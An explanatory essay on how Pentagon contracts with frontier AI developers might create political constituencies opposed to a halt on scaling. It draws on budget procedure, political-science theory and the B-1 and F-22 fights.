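# Defense contracts with frontier AI developers and the interests they create

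## Frontier AI developers, defense buying and the argument about interests

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. "General-purpose" means that nobody builds the model for one job: the same program can write computer code, summarize a lease or sort through intelligence reports. Since 2024 several of these companies have changed their rules to permit military use, and US defense and intelligence agencies have become their customers. Critics of the deals argue, in various forms, that they also create a political interest: people inside and outside government who would lose something if the development of larger models stopped. To follow that argument one needs to know a little about how developers build their models and rather more about how the Pentagon spends money. (The Pentagon is the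 US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.)

### Scaling and a halt

A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it to improve its output. This can take months on many thousands of specialized chips. The result is a file that anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run for years. Running it also costs money, but doesn't require repeating the training.

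Scaling means training successive models with more computing power, data and money to make them more capable. Developers do it because models trained with more computing power have fairly regularly turned out better. Scaling is expensive, and a developer has to commit to chips, buildings and electricity well before it knows exactly what the next model will be able to do or who will pay for it.

A halt would be a binding stop, national or international, to the training of more capable frontier models. If Congress passed one, an Army supply office that uses a model to draft orders for spare parts would keep the model. The developer could still charge for it and fix its faults, but could not train a more capable successor. The law's drafters would have to settle some unclear cases, such as whether retraining an old model on classified data makes it "more capable". A company that voluntarily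 delays a model has not halted in this sense, because it can start again whenever it likes.

### From the President's request to the payment

Before the Pentagon can buy an AI system, it has to set its funding priorities through an annual process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, civilian and military leaders use this process to decide which programs to fund. The result is the Pentagon's part of the President's budget request to Congress and an updated five-year funding plan.

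The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory board, complained in 2019 that the department's budget process needs two years or more of lead time, which is a long time in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* reports both this complaint and the reply from the system's defenders that, when something urgent comes up, the department can amend its request or move money between purposes within the authority Congress gives it.

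Congress then acts twice. The armed services committees write an authorization act, which sets policy, creates or ends programs and states how much Congress thinks they should get. As a rule it provides no money. The money comes from an appropriation act, which a different pair of committees writes. An appropriation is one form of what GAO's *Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) calls budget authority, meaning authority in law to take on financial obligations that lead to payments now or later. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.)

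A program can therefore be authorized but have no money. It may also have to wait, because Congress often fails to finish its appropriation bills by October 1, when the fiscal year begins. Congress then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running at about the previous funding level and normally prevents the Pentagon from starting anything new. Congress can also fund the Pentagon outside the yearly spending bills through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority.

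Once Congress has appropriated money, the Pentagon can obligate it, which means making a legally binding commitment to spend it, usually by signing a contract or adding work to an existing one. Officials who obligate money before Congress has appropriated it, or obligate more than the amount available, break the Antideficiency Act, as Protect Democracy's *Using OMB’s Apportionment Website* explains. The payment, called an outlay, follows when the contractor delivers and sends a bill, sometimes in a later fiscal year.

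A newspaper can accurately report quite different figures for the same military AI project, depending on whether the figure is the amount the President requested, Congress authorized, Congress appropriated, the Pentagon obligated or the contractor received. Anyone who wants a program to survive has to win support for it at more than one stage, and do so again the next year.

### Why a contract ceiling is not revenue

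The figure that companies and reporters most often give for a contract is its ceiling, the most the government may spend under it. The words "up to" indicate a ceiling. For example, the deals the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 were each worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

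A hypothetical contract shows how much the numbers can differ. Suppose the Pentagon signs a two-year contract with a developer called Larkfield for a tool that helps planners move fuel and ammunition. The contract has a ceiling of $100 million.

- On signing day the Pentagon obligates $10 million. Larkfield's press release mentions the $100 million.
- During the first year Larkfield delivers a test version, bills for the full $10 million and gets it.
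- In the second year the Pentagon obligates another $15 million for a version that works on a classified network. Larkfield delivers $12 million worth of that work. The office then loses interest in the last feature, cancels it and takes back the remaining $3 million.

The Pentagon has obligated a total of $25 million, and Larkfield has received $22 million, or $11 million a year. The Pentagon never committed the other $75 million under the ceiling. The $22 million is revenue, and if Larkfield spent $20 million on engineers and computers to do the work, its profit is $2 million.

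The ceiling lets an office add work quickly if the test goes well, and it gives the company a reason to hope for more work. But it does not measure how much the company depends on the customer or how much the customer has bought.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine AI firms' Pentagon work, and reported that the contract ceilings were much higher. The nine are a wider group than the frontier developers. The magazine picked firms that had recent awards from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) or owned a sizable stake in a company with such an award. The $5.8 billion is about 0.6 percent of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion.

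### Other transaction agreements

Most Pentagon buying follows procurement law, which governs how officials advertise contracts, compare bids, check prices and handle protests from losing bidders. An other transaction agreement avoids most of these rules. The name comes from the statute and means a transaction "other" than an ordinary contract, grant or cooperative agreement. *Defense Primer* (Carpenter and Neenan, 2024) defines these agreements as legally binding contracts exempt from many federal procurement laws and regulations. The exemption gives the Pentagon more freedom in how it seeks, negotiates and awards a deal, but it also removes rules that Congress and regulators wrote to promote transparency, accountability and competition.

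NASA first used this kind of agreement in the 1950s, to keep up with the Soviet Union in space. The Pentagon long used it to pay for research and prototypes, but a company could build a prototype that everyone liked and then run out of money while waiting for a production contract. People in the trade call this gap the Valley of Death. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traces the change to an amendment of fewer than 150 words in the defense authorization act for 2016, which let the Pentagon move a successful prototype agreement straight into production. Lauren Dailey, a procurement specialist at the Pentagon's new Silicon Valley office, noticed what the amendment made possible.

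Her office paired it with a quick contest called a commercial solutions opening. The Pentagon describes a problem, companies pitch solutions in short papers, slides and demonstrations, and officials may pick several winners. Because the Pentagon treats this as a competition, a winner whose prototype succeeds can go on to a production agreement without competing again. A small early award can therefore lead to a much larger one, on terms the company and the Pentagon negotiate, including who owns the data and the software.

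The Pentagon's use of other transactions has grown quickly. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, with the 2024 awards totaling $18 billion. Production agreements that followed prototypes were still a small part of this, though they rose from $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2024. The National Law Review's *Other Transactions* reports that in March 2025 the Defense Secretary told the department to use commercial solutions openings and other transactions by default when it buys software under its fast-track process.

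Spending under these agreements is hard to trace. They do not appear in USAspending, the usual public database for looking up federal contracts, and the yearly list sent to Congress is not public. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many agreements it had, what they were worth or which had moved into production. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon buying under President Obama and encouraged the agreements in some cases, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

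### The argument in four claims

The worry that military spending breeds its own defenders is older than AI, and Eisenhower gave it its famous name, the military-industrial complex, in 1961. Applied to frontier AI and to a halt, the argument comes to this:

1. Developers now permit military use of their models and sell them to defense agencies.
2. The deals produce budgets, programs and careers.
3. The people who hold those budgets, programs and careers need further scaling, and not only the use of existing models.
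4. They have enough political weight to make a halt much harder.

If all four conditions hold, the deals have created a constituency for scaling, meaning a group whose money, programs or careers depend on a policy and which can act politically to keep it. The argument needs all four. A supply office that uses a model for spare-parts orders may fight hard for its budget and staff, but if its current model is good enough, it has no reason to oppose a halt to scaling. A colonel whose project only makes sense if next year's model is much better does have a reason, though even a hundred such colonels might be outvoted.

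The conclusion that defense deals would make a halt "much harder" also depends on how much resistance they add. A halt would be hard even without defense sales, because developers have investors, commercial customers and data centers to pay for. Officials' motives are also difficult to determine, since one who opposes a halt because it would end his program will probably give the same testimony as one who opposes it because he thinks China would not stop.

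### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

William Hartung, who has long studied the arms industry, and Janet Abou-Elias, his colleague at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, make a similar argument. *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) describes a military-tech sector that now donates to political campaigns, hires former officials and has its own executives in government posts. Abou-Elias and Hartung would treat such firms as vendors with "no right to attempt to shape our military budget or foreign policy". In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, they add that the Pentagon itself uses AI as publicity to get more money. Neither article discusses training larger models, and the first is mostly about Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

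Roberto González of San José State University, who has written on Silicon Valley and the military for Brown University's Costs of War project, compares the defense-tech boom to the California Gold Rush, except that the gold is taxpayers' money. He told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that many startups will fail, but that the money available can keep growing as long as taxpayers can be persuaded to let the Pentagon's budget grow.

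The AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the social effects of AI, comes closest to making the claim about political weight. Its *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the large firms have positioned themselves as "too strategically important" to fail. The institute has also written that talk of an arms race with China makes any restraint on the companies look like an obstacle to national security. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) similarly argues that government procurement, above all for the military and surveillance, props up the industry's business model and helps to entrench AI in the state bureaucracy.

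Writers on AI risk fear lock-in, a state in which past commitments have made stopping so hard that it is unlikely even if it would now be judged best. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects national security agencies to draw frontier AI into their domain whatever anyone says, and warns that blind trust in the process would bring "self-entrenching power concentration" closer. His concern is related to lock-in, but it is about who ends up controlling the technology rather than whether anyone could stop its growth.

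Most of the doubts about this argument rest on remarks about other subjects. Dailey, explaining in 2021 why the Pentagon had to change to attract technology companies, said that in Silicon Valley it was "not even an important minority buyer". *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observes that private firms play a leading role at the frontier and that commercial incentives will probably do much to shape how AI develops. A doubter can use both points to argue that if businesses and consumers pay for scaling, its strongest defenders would exist without defense contracts.

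Another reason for doubt comes from Kendall, who told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, "When technology provides an advantage in warfare, it's adopted." If he is right, officers want better models for the same reason they want better radar, and would ask for them even if no company had ever hired a lobbyist.

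## What it means for a contract to create a constituency

A group is a constituency for a policy when its members get a benefit that depends on the policy, know that it does, and have some means of acting politically to keep it. An officer who wants a better model because it would help him win a war does not belong to a constituency for that reason alone, since he may lose nothing if Congress says no. A contract creates a constituency when it causes people who did not meet all three conditions to meet them. It can also strengthen a group that already met them.

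The benefit can be profit, a salary, a budget, a promotion or a project somebody has worked on for ten years. Such a benefit depends on the policy if the group would lose it when the policy ended and could not easily replace it. Larkfield, the invented developer, brought in $11 million a year from the Pentagon with its fuel-planning tool. If an airline would immediately pay as much for the same engineers, Larkfield hardly depends on the Pentagon. But a Larkfield engineer with a security clearance and fifteen years' knowledge of how the Army stores fuel may have more to lose than the company.

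People can depend on a policy without knowing it. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) discusses two tests of whether they know, which Douglas Arnold had applied to voters. The policy's effect has to be visible, so that people notice it, and traceable, so that they can connect it to a government action and to someone they can reward or blame. A manufacturer sees at once what a tariff does for his profits, but few of his customers think of trade policy when they pay his prices. Similarly, Larkfield's managers know who pays their invoices, while a worker who makes cooling pipes for a data center may not know that a defense contract helped to pay for them.

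The means of acting can be money, votes, an organization, access to officials or knowledge. Pierson notes that when a policy works only with information or skilled people that a group controls, the group can more easily turn its wishes into policy. Campbell (2012), reviewing research on how social programs affect the public, writes that policies alter people's "capacities, interests, and beliefs", which correspond roughly to means, benefit and awareness.

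A constituency supports a specific policy, so a group that fights to renew a contract may not care about scaling.

### Customers, lobbies, technical dependence and lock-in

An Army office that could happily switch from Larkfield's tool to a competitor's in a month is only a customer. It starts to become part of a constituency when its budget and staff exist because it buys such tools.

A lobby is an organization that tries to influence government. It may work for a constituency, but some lobbies represent people who have strong beliefs and no money at stake. A constituency can also act without a lobby. For example, a town that depends on a shipyard may vote for whoever promises to keep the shipyard open.

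Technical dependence concerns equipment. If a depot's ordering software stops working without a certain model, the depot depends on that model, whether or not anyone there has noticed. This dependence makes the model expensive to remove, but a halt to scaling would leave the model in place.

Lock-in is harder to distinguish from a constituency because both make a policy hard to stop. Pierson borrows the idea of lock-in from economic historians, whose standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. More efficient layouts soon appeared, but the industry needed a common standard and already had one. The economist Brian Arthur listed the conditions that make such an outcome likely: high set-up costs, skills and products that improve with use, gains from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations, because people avoid options they expect to lose.

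Public pensions are a political example of the same thing. In the United States, current workers pay for the pensions of current retirees. If the government moved everyone to private savings, one generation would pay twice, for its parents' pensions and for its own. Pierson thinks this partly explains why Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system. Britain had never built a mature earnings-related scheme, so Margaret Thatcher faced a much smaller double payment and could shift retirement income toward private provision.

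Nobody needs to defend a policy that is locked in. Pierson observes that lock-in usually results in an absence of conflict, since the alternatives no longer look plausible. A constituency, by contrast, becomes visible when somebody threatens the policy, and it can lose. A constituency can also lead to lock-in. If it wins its budget fight every year for twenty years, everyone else has that time to build around the policy, and by then the policy would be just as hard to end without the constituency.

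The two also call for different remedies. Congress can sometimes buy off a constituency, for example by giving a contractor other work. But compensating Larkfield's engineers would not help an army that had forgotten how to plan fuel deliveries without their software.

### Influence that nobody has to seek

In his televised farewell address on January 17, 1961, three days before leaving office, President Eisenhower described the military-industrial complex as new to the country. Until the Second World War, he said, the United States had no arms industry, and civilian manufacturers could make weapons when needed. By 1961 it had a permanent arms industry and three and a half million people working directly in the defense establishment, and it spent more each year on military security than all US corporations earned in net income. He said every city and every state house felt the influence of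 this establishment and industry (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*).

He then warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". Influence can be unsought because a firm that employs 4,000 people in a state affects how the state's senators vote, even if it never contacts them and has no plan to influence them. Some later writers focus mainly on this kind of influence. Salisbury (2024), in *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, a doctoral thesis on the military-industrial complex, argues that the complex's effects emerge from the behavior of many actors whom nobody coordinates, and takes the waste and gaps in capability as evidence that there is no master plan. *The American Warfare State*, a book on the domestic politics of military spending, similarly treats the permanent military industry as largely a by-product of institutions pursuing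 their own separate goals.

In his second, less famous warning, Eisenhower said that research had become complex and costly, and that the federal government paid for or directed a growing share of it. He feared that government money might come to dominate the nation's scholars and, conversely, that public policy might "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

By then scientists had been living with the first danger for some time. According to Salisbury, the Navy's new research office had contracts for 602 academic projects by August 1946, and these employed more than 4,000 scientists. Lee DuBridge, who had run the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in 1949 that science living on "crumbs" from weapons programs was doomed, even if the crumbs were nourishing. These scientists had a dependent benefit, and judging by DuBridge's complaint,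 they were well aware of it.

Eisenhower did not say how an elite of scientists might capture policy, but Pierson's remark about knowledge suggests one way. Officials who cannot judge a technology themselves have to ask the people who build it, and those people have projects of their own. They can have influence without many votes or much money. If this is right, Eisenhower's second warning may fit frontier AI developers better than his first, because there are few of them and the government often needs their help to find out what their models can do.

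Five years before the speech, the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the leaders of the corporations, the military and the executive branch together made the most important national decisions. He saw a "coincidence of interest" between generals and executives, whose institutions each needed what the other had. He thought the three groups were often in some tension, but came together on certain points and in times of crisis.

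Mills thought their cohesion was partly social. They came from similar families, went to similar colleges and belonged to the same clubs. More important to Mills, their institutions admitted, praised and promoted people by similar standards, so an admiral could easily see things as a company president did. This would help explain how a group becomes aware of a common interest without anyone organizing it.

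Mills also warned that one cannot infer the direction of policy from the careers of the people who make it, because a rich man may speak for the poor and a self-made man may serve the oldest vested interests. One has to look at their decisions too. A list of retired generals on company boards is therefore evidence of connections, but more evidence is needed to show that those connections changed a vote or a contract. Salisbury adds that Mills wrote when the military's standing was unusually high, and that his picture gives too little weight to industry and civilian government in later decades.

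### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

The people who gain from a military contract are a small minority of those who pay for it, yet the majority often doesn't outvote them. One reason, given in the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that a few people with a lot at stake can organize more easily than many people with a little at stake each.

Suppose a program costs $300 million a year and has no military value. If 150 million taxpayers share the cost equally, each pays $2. The contractor makes a profit of $30 million. Now suppose that either side can spend $1 million on a campaign that shifts the program's chance of survival by ten percentage points in that side's favor.

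The campaign is worth a tenth of $30 million, or $3 million, to the contractor, so it is willing to spend the $1 million. To taxpayers as a group, the opposing campaign is worth a tenth of $300 million, or $30 million, but to each of them it is worth only 20 cents. Nobody will spend $1 million to gain 20 cents, and a taxpayer who gives nothing still gets his 20 cents if others pay, so the opposing campaign goes unfunded.

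Firms can have the same problem. If ten equal companies share the $30 million, the campaign is worth only $300,000 to each, and none of them will pay for it alone. Ten companies can solve this by forming a trade association, which 150 million taxpayers cannot do. The example also leaves out the contractor's employees, some of whom stand to lose a year's pay or more.

The American Prospect (2001) applied this reasoning to defense cuts that it favored. The Americans who would gain most from spending the savings on public services took no part in the security debate, and their interests were "diffuse against a powerful entrenched lobby and bureaucracy".

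Large groups do sometimes organize, usually because someone offers members a benefit that outsiders can't get. Pierson's example is the American Association of Retired Persons, which sold its members health insurance, first because the elderly had no public coverage and later to fill the gaps in Medicare. In the process it became a stronger lobby for the elderly than any other country had. We can use Olson's logic to identify which side starts with an advantage, but not which side will win. It gives some reason for pessimism about a halt to scaling, because if the risks of more capable models are real, a halt would protect nearly everybody, and a group that large is very hard to organize.

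### The triangle and the production line

A contractor with reason to act still needs someone in government who will respond. In *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (1981), Gordon Adams described an iron triangle of the defense bureaucracy, Congress and the arms industry. A Pentagon office wants its budget, a company wants orders, and a committee member wants work for the district and help with the next campaign. Each can give the others some of what they want. Adams traced these exchanges through companies' Washington offices, campaign contributions, hiring of government personnel and seats on federal advisory committees.

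He called the result a "policy sub-government", cut off from ordinary policymaking. He thought the participants work hard to keep outsiders away and in time become "unwitting victims of their own isolation", convinced that what is good for them is good for the public. This makes their motives hard for anyone to judge, including themselves. An official inside the triangle who testifies that the country needs his program is probably sincere.

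Salisbury objects that real institutions do not behave like the fixed corners of a triangle. The White House, Congress and the civil service often want different things, companies rise and fall, and universities, which are important in military research, have no place in the triangle. The objection seems fair, especially for a new industry whose members do not all want the same thing from the government. But it is compatible with Adams's main point that a constituency with allies in both the office that spends the money and the committee that grants it is much stronger than one with only a lobbyist.

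The political scientist James Kurth (1984) focused more on timing in *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*. He explained weapons buying by two economic imperatives, which he called follow-on and bail-out. Under the follow-on imperative, a production line receives a new contract as the old one ends. Under the bail-out imperative, the government supports a struggling weapons maker.

A follow-on contract generally serves to keep a production line open. For example, a factory with special tools and trained workers may be two years from finishing its last order. If no order follows, the company will lay off the workers and close the line, so it proposes a successor product that the same line can build. The military may have only a mild interest in the successor, but it wants the factory available in the next war, and local legislators don't want it to close before the next election. The date of the new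 contract therefore depends much more on when the old one runs out than on what any enemy has done in the meantime.

Defenders of the practice make much the same point in more favorable terms. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* argues that Congress must consider the "brain drain" before it permanently closes a major production line, because skilled workers who leave are difficult and expensive to get back. It adds that workforce concerns alone should not decide what the Pentagon buys. In a July page on Lockheed Martin's factories, CNAS (2026) argues for a "sustained production horizon", to which industry would respond with capital, workers and technology. These arguments are reasonable, since a country that closes its only submarine yard in a quiet decade may regret it. But a self-interested contractor would make the same arguments,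 and a reader can't tell from the words alone whether self-interest is behind them.

A frontier developer's nearest equivalent of a production line is its research staff and computing clusters. The developer can keep both busy with work for businesses and consumers, whereas a missile factory has no such customers. The follow-on imperative should therefore be weaker for the developer unless defense work comes to occupy people or machines that have no other use.

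### Policies that make their own defenders

In all these accounts, the interest groups mostly exist already. Pierson studies how a policy can produce them, a process political scientists call policy feedback. He quotes E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics", and then tries to work out the steps by which this happens.

First, a policy hands out what Pierson calls "spoils", which give recipients a reason to organize. Union veterans of the American Civil War received pensions, Congress made the terms more generous, and the veterans then organized to demand still better ones. Second, a policy can supply the resources for organizing. In Sweden the government let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join, and the unions grew powerful. Pierson notes that Olson thought the government had created the American Farm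 Bureau, which later became a very influential farm lobby. Third, a policy can include a group in official decision-making, and officials may then find it hard to manage without the group.

A defense contract can plausibly create a constituency on a small scale. It pays people, gives a company a reason to open a Washington office, and puts the company's engineers in weekly meetings with the colonels who will write the next requirement.

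Feedback can also work against a policy. When Congress passed regulations in the early 1970s that covered many industries at once, business executives discovered how much they had in common and founded or revived organizations to fight back. Middle-class reformers regarded Civil War pensions as scandalous patronage, and their disgust helped hold back federal social spending until the 1930s. An AI contract that embarrasses the Pentagon might do as much to organize opponents as supporters.

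Pierson acknowledges that this research had established little. He had many persuasive cases, but nobody knew how common such effects were or when to expect them. He guessed that feedback matters most where interest groups are not yet well established, because a small early advantage tends to reinforce itself. This applies only partly to frontier AI. Its politics are new, but the companies were already large and well funded when they signed their first big defense contracts, so the contracts were more likely to give an existing group another reason to act than to create a new one.

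He also suggests two ways to test a claim of feedback. One is to start from the policy and trace the money and access it gives to particular groups. The other is to start from a group and work backward to see whether the policy supplied what holds the group together. Either method would work for AI contracts, but both require more than showing that a group favors the policy now, since the group may have favored it all along.

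### The rival explanation

On the simplest account, governments buy weapons because they have enemies. Officers study what an opponent can do, form a doctrine for fighting him, and ask for the equipment it requires. On this view, contractors and congressional districts affect the price and the location of the work, but most of the rest depends on the threat. Eisenhower believed much of this. Just before his warning about the military-industrial complex, he said that "we recognize the imperative need for this development".

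Kurth tested four kinds of explanation against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations: strategic (based on threats), bureaucratic, democratic and economic. His own economic explanation helped explain many of the decisions, but it did not easily fit MIRV, the program to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile. Strategy and bureaucracy seemed to explain that program better, and he concluded that no single theory was enough. *The Pit and the Pendulum*, an essay on the swings in US military policy between expensive and cheap postures, rejects both the balance of power and the military-industrial complex as adequate explanations. It instead explains the swings by pressure from particular political and geographical constituencies that favor more military spending.

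The two explanations usually predict the same thing. When a rival is building missiles and the missile factory is running short of orders, both predict that the Pentagon will buy missiles. The best test is a program whose threat has faded or which the military no longer wants. If threats and doctrine were driving the program, its funding should stop, wherever the factories are. If a constituency was sustaining it, the funding should continue, probably with a new justification, and its loudest defenders should be the people who stand to lose if it ends. The timing of contracts is also evidence. New orders that follow changes in an opponent's forces suggest a response to the threat, while new orders that arrive whenever a production line is about to close suggest Kurth's follow-on imperative.

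The people who assess the threat may themselves belong to the constituency, so a researcher needs an assessment from somebody with nothing to gain. A careful government may also keep a program going for some years after a threat fades, in case it returns.

A halt to scaling that also bound China, and that the United States could verify, would help reveal why officials oppose a halt. An official who objects because China would not stop should then drop most of his opposition, but one whose program needs next year's model should still object, because he would lose the model whether or not China stopped. Nobody has been able to run this test, and doubts about verification would make the result less clear, but officials can at least say in advance what they would do.

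### Signs of a constituency

Without such a test, one can look for five signs that follow from the mechanisms above. Each bears on one or more of the three conditions.

- A recurring budget line, meaning an entry under which Congress provides money year after year. A single contract may leave nothing to defend once it ends, whereas a line has a history, a manager who must justify it and a figure that a friendly legislator can restore. A steady military need produces recurring lines too, so this sign is weak alone.
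- An office with its own staff. People whose jobs consist of running a program have a dependent benefit and certainly know it. They also write the documents on which other officials rely. It matters whether the Pentagon could move them to other work without much loss to them.
- Work spread over many congressional districts. CNAS puts the number of Lockheed Martin's suppliers at more than 13,000, and a company like that can find an affected employer in a great many districts. The spread need not be a political strategy, since complicated weapons have many parts, but it has political effects either way.
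- A career path. If officers win promotion by running AI programs and can expect to continue in the industry afterward, their prospects depend on the programs over decades. Mills's caution applies here: the path shows an interest, and one still has to show that people acted on it.
- Resistance when somebody proposes cuts. This is the most direct evidence, because it shows all three conditions at work together. It can also come from people who honestly fear the enemy, so one should look at what they would accept instead. An office that takes a cheaper substitute from another supplier probably cares about the capability. One that refuses any substitute is more likely to be protecting the program.

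A lack of resistance may mean that no constituency exists, that nobody has proposed a cut yet, or that the policy is so entrenched that nobody thinks to propose one.

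## How far constituencies protected earlier weapons programs

The B-1 bomber best supports the theory that a weapons program creates its own defenders. The Air Force wanted it to replace the B-52, last delivered in 1962, and planned to fly it into the Soviet Union low enough that radar would have trouble finding it. Jimmy Carter cancelled the bomber in 1977, but Ronald Reagan ordered 100 of them in 1981.

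### The bomber that came back

Journalist Nick Kotz told the story of the B-1 bomber in *Wild Blue Yonder* (1988). His shorter account, *The Chesapeake Bay Goose Hunt, the Beautiful Secretary*, puts the cost at $28 billion, plus billions for earlier research, and counts contracts with 5,200 companies in 48 states. That count includes work on the aircraft built after the program was revived, so there were probably fewer contractors when Carter cancelled the bomber.

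Kotz describes how the Air Force and its contractor, Rockwell International, used this network. In the mid-1970s officers and company lobbyists met at the Pentagon to match each member of Congress with the person most likely to win his vote. For Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee they chose the lobbyist for Avco, which had a subcontract potentially worth $1 billion to build the B-1's wings in Nashville. They kept tally sheets of each member's past and probable future votes on the plane. Kotz notes that the law forbids military officers to lobby Congress.

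The Department of Defense's *Analysis of House Voting Records*, a memorandum in the Ford presidential library, sorts House members into "firm", "swing" and "loss" based on votes from 1974, including one on the B-1. It fits Kotz's account of the tally sheets, but doesn't prove that officers coordinated with Rockwell. According to Kirkus Reviews (1988), Kotz's book also documents how the military services threatened to close bases to punish lawmakers who voted against their favorite projects.

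The lobbying became more organized as Congress became less friendly. In August 1973 the Senate Armed Services Committee cut $100 million from the B-1 request to show dissatisfaction with the program's management. The next year 31 senators voted to halve the development money. The House voted 309 to 94 against an amendment to cancel the plane, which suggests the B-1 was still quite safe there.

Gerald Ford's last budget plan included 244 B-1 bombers. Jimmy Carter, who had called the bomber wasteful during his campaign, cancelled production on June 30, 1977, because he thought cruise missiles launched from existing B-52s could do the job for less money. According to Time's *Carter's Big Decision*, no president had ever cancelled so large a weapon so close to production.

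Congress still had to decide on the funding, which took almost eight months. On July 18 the Senate voted 59 to 36 to cut the next year's B-1 procurement, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The House had funded the bomber in its version of the bill, but on September 8 it accepted the cut by 202 to 199, also according to Voteview, a margin that two members could have reversed by switching sides.

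In his *Budget Rescissions Message to the Congress* (1977), Carter also asked Congress to take back $462 million it had appropriated before the cancellation. According to Voteview, the House refused in December by 191 to 166, the Senate insisted on the cut by 58 to 37 on February 1, 1978, and the House agreed three weeks later by 234 to 182. In Responsible Statecraft's *When Carter killed the B-1 Bomber*, a peace campaigner recalls standing with his colleagues on one side of the door to the House in 1977 while uniformed Air Force lobbyists stood on the other.

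The B-1's constituency fought its cancellation and lost, but four prototypes kept flying. The Los Angeles Times' *A Send-Off for Last B-1 Bomber* attributes this to Congress, which insisted on a test program at Edwards Air Force Base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006) describes the tests as the Pentagon's insurance in case it needed the plane later. Both accounts may be right, since legislators who wanted to save the B-1 would naturally have described the tests as insurance.

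By 1980 Iran was holding American hostages, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and was adding large, accurate missiles, and Carter looked weak. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980) cites his statement, made when he canceled the B-1, that he might have to change his mind if relations with the Soviets deteriorated drastically. Some members of Congress now asked him to do that. He didn't, so Congress appropriated money for a new long-range combat aircraft and ordered the Pentagon to select one by March 1981. Reagan had promised to restore American strength, and in October 1981 he announced the 100 B-1s along with 132 newer stealth bombers, which radar could hardly detect.

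Neither jobs nor the Soviet threat fully explains that decision. The stealth bomber was the better answer to the threat, and Harold Brown, who had been Carter's defense secretary, thought the case for the B-1 was much weaker in 1981 than in 1977. Reagan's own defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, doubted that the B-1 would be useful for long enough to justify its cost. The Air Force's chief of staff supported it partly because the Soviet leadership would soon see it and take notice.

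Another problem with the jobs explanation is that most of the people who would benefit from the revival didn't yet have the jobs they were supposedly defending. According to the Los Angeles Times, the production schedule set in 1982 required creating a 27,000-person work force and several new factories. After the cancellation, there were still four aircraft, a company with a finished design, and a group of officers who had wanted a new bomber for two decades.

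Kotz took those officers' beliefs seriously. In *A Crash Before Takeoff*, a review of Kotz's *Wild Blue Yonder*, the former Army War College scholar Summers (1988) quotes Kotz's description of the military-industrial complex as "a community of interests, backgrounds, professions and ideologies" and not a conspiracy. Summers thought Kotz had found the fundamental flaw in the theory that air power alone could win wars. If Kotz was right about the role of ideology, the B-1 might have had loyal supporters even with all its parts made in a single state.

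Most plausibly, the constituency kept the B-1 available, and Reagan's election and a year of alarming events brought it back. Without the prototypes, Reagan might have gone straight to the stealth bomber. But if Carter had won a second term, the B-1 would probably never have gone into production.

### The fighter that stopped at 187

Supporters of the F-22 fighter could also point to jobs, and their program was much larger. By 2009 the Pentagon had invested an estimated $65 billion in it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009), although the plane had not flown in Iraq or Afghanistan. Senator Carl Levin noted in the Congressional Record that George W. Bush had tried to end production at 183 planes. Robert Gates, defense secretary under both Bush and Barack Obama, recommended stopping at 187.

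The Senate Armed Services Committee nevertheless voted narrowly to add $1.75 billion for seven more aircraft, against the wishes of its two leaders, Levin, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican. Seven aircraft would have made little difference to a force of 187, but the order would have kept the factory open for at least another budget round.

On July 21, 2009, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to remove funding for additional F-22 fighters. WBUR (2009) reported that the administration had lobbied hard for the cut against legislators who feared job losses at home, and that Obama had threatened what would have been the first veto of his presidency. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, McCain argued that the F-35 fighter would be sufficient and suggested that the committee had added the F-22s as a jobs measure.

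The Washington Times (2009) reports that 43 Democrats and 15 Republicans voted for the cut, while 14 Democrats and 26 Republicans voted against it. Party loyalty mattered, but 29 senators voted against most of their own party. Some may have been thinking of factories in their home states and others of the Air Force's needs, but their motives can't be determined from the vote totals.

After the Senate dropped funding for more F-22s, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senate Drops F-22 Funding, But Fat Lady Hasn’t Sung* pointed out that the House had already passed a bill with money for them. The House agreed to drop the money later that year, and production ended at 187.

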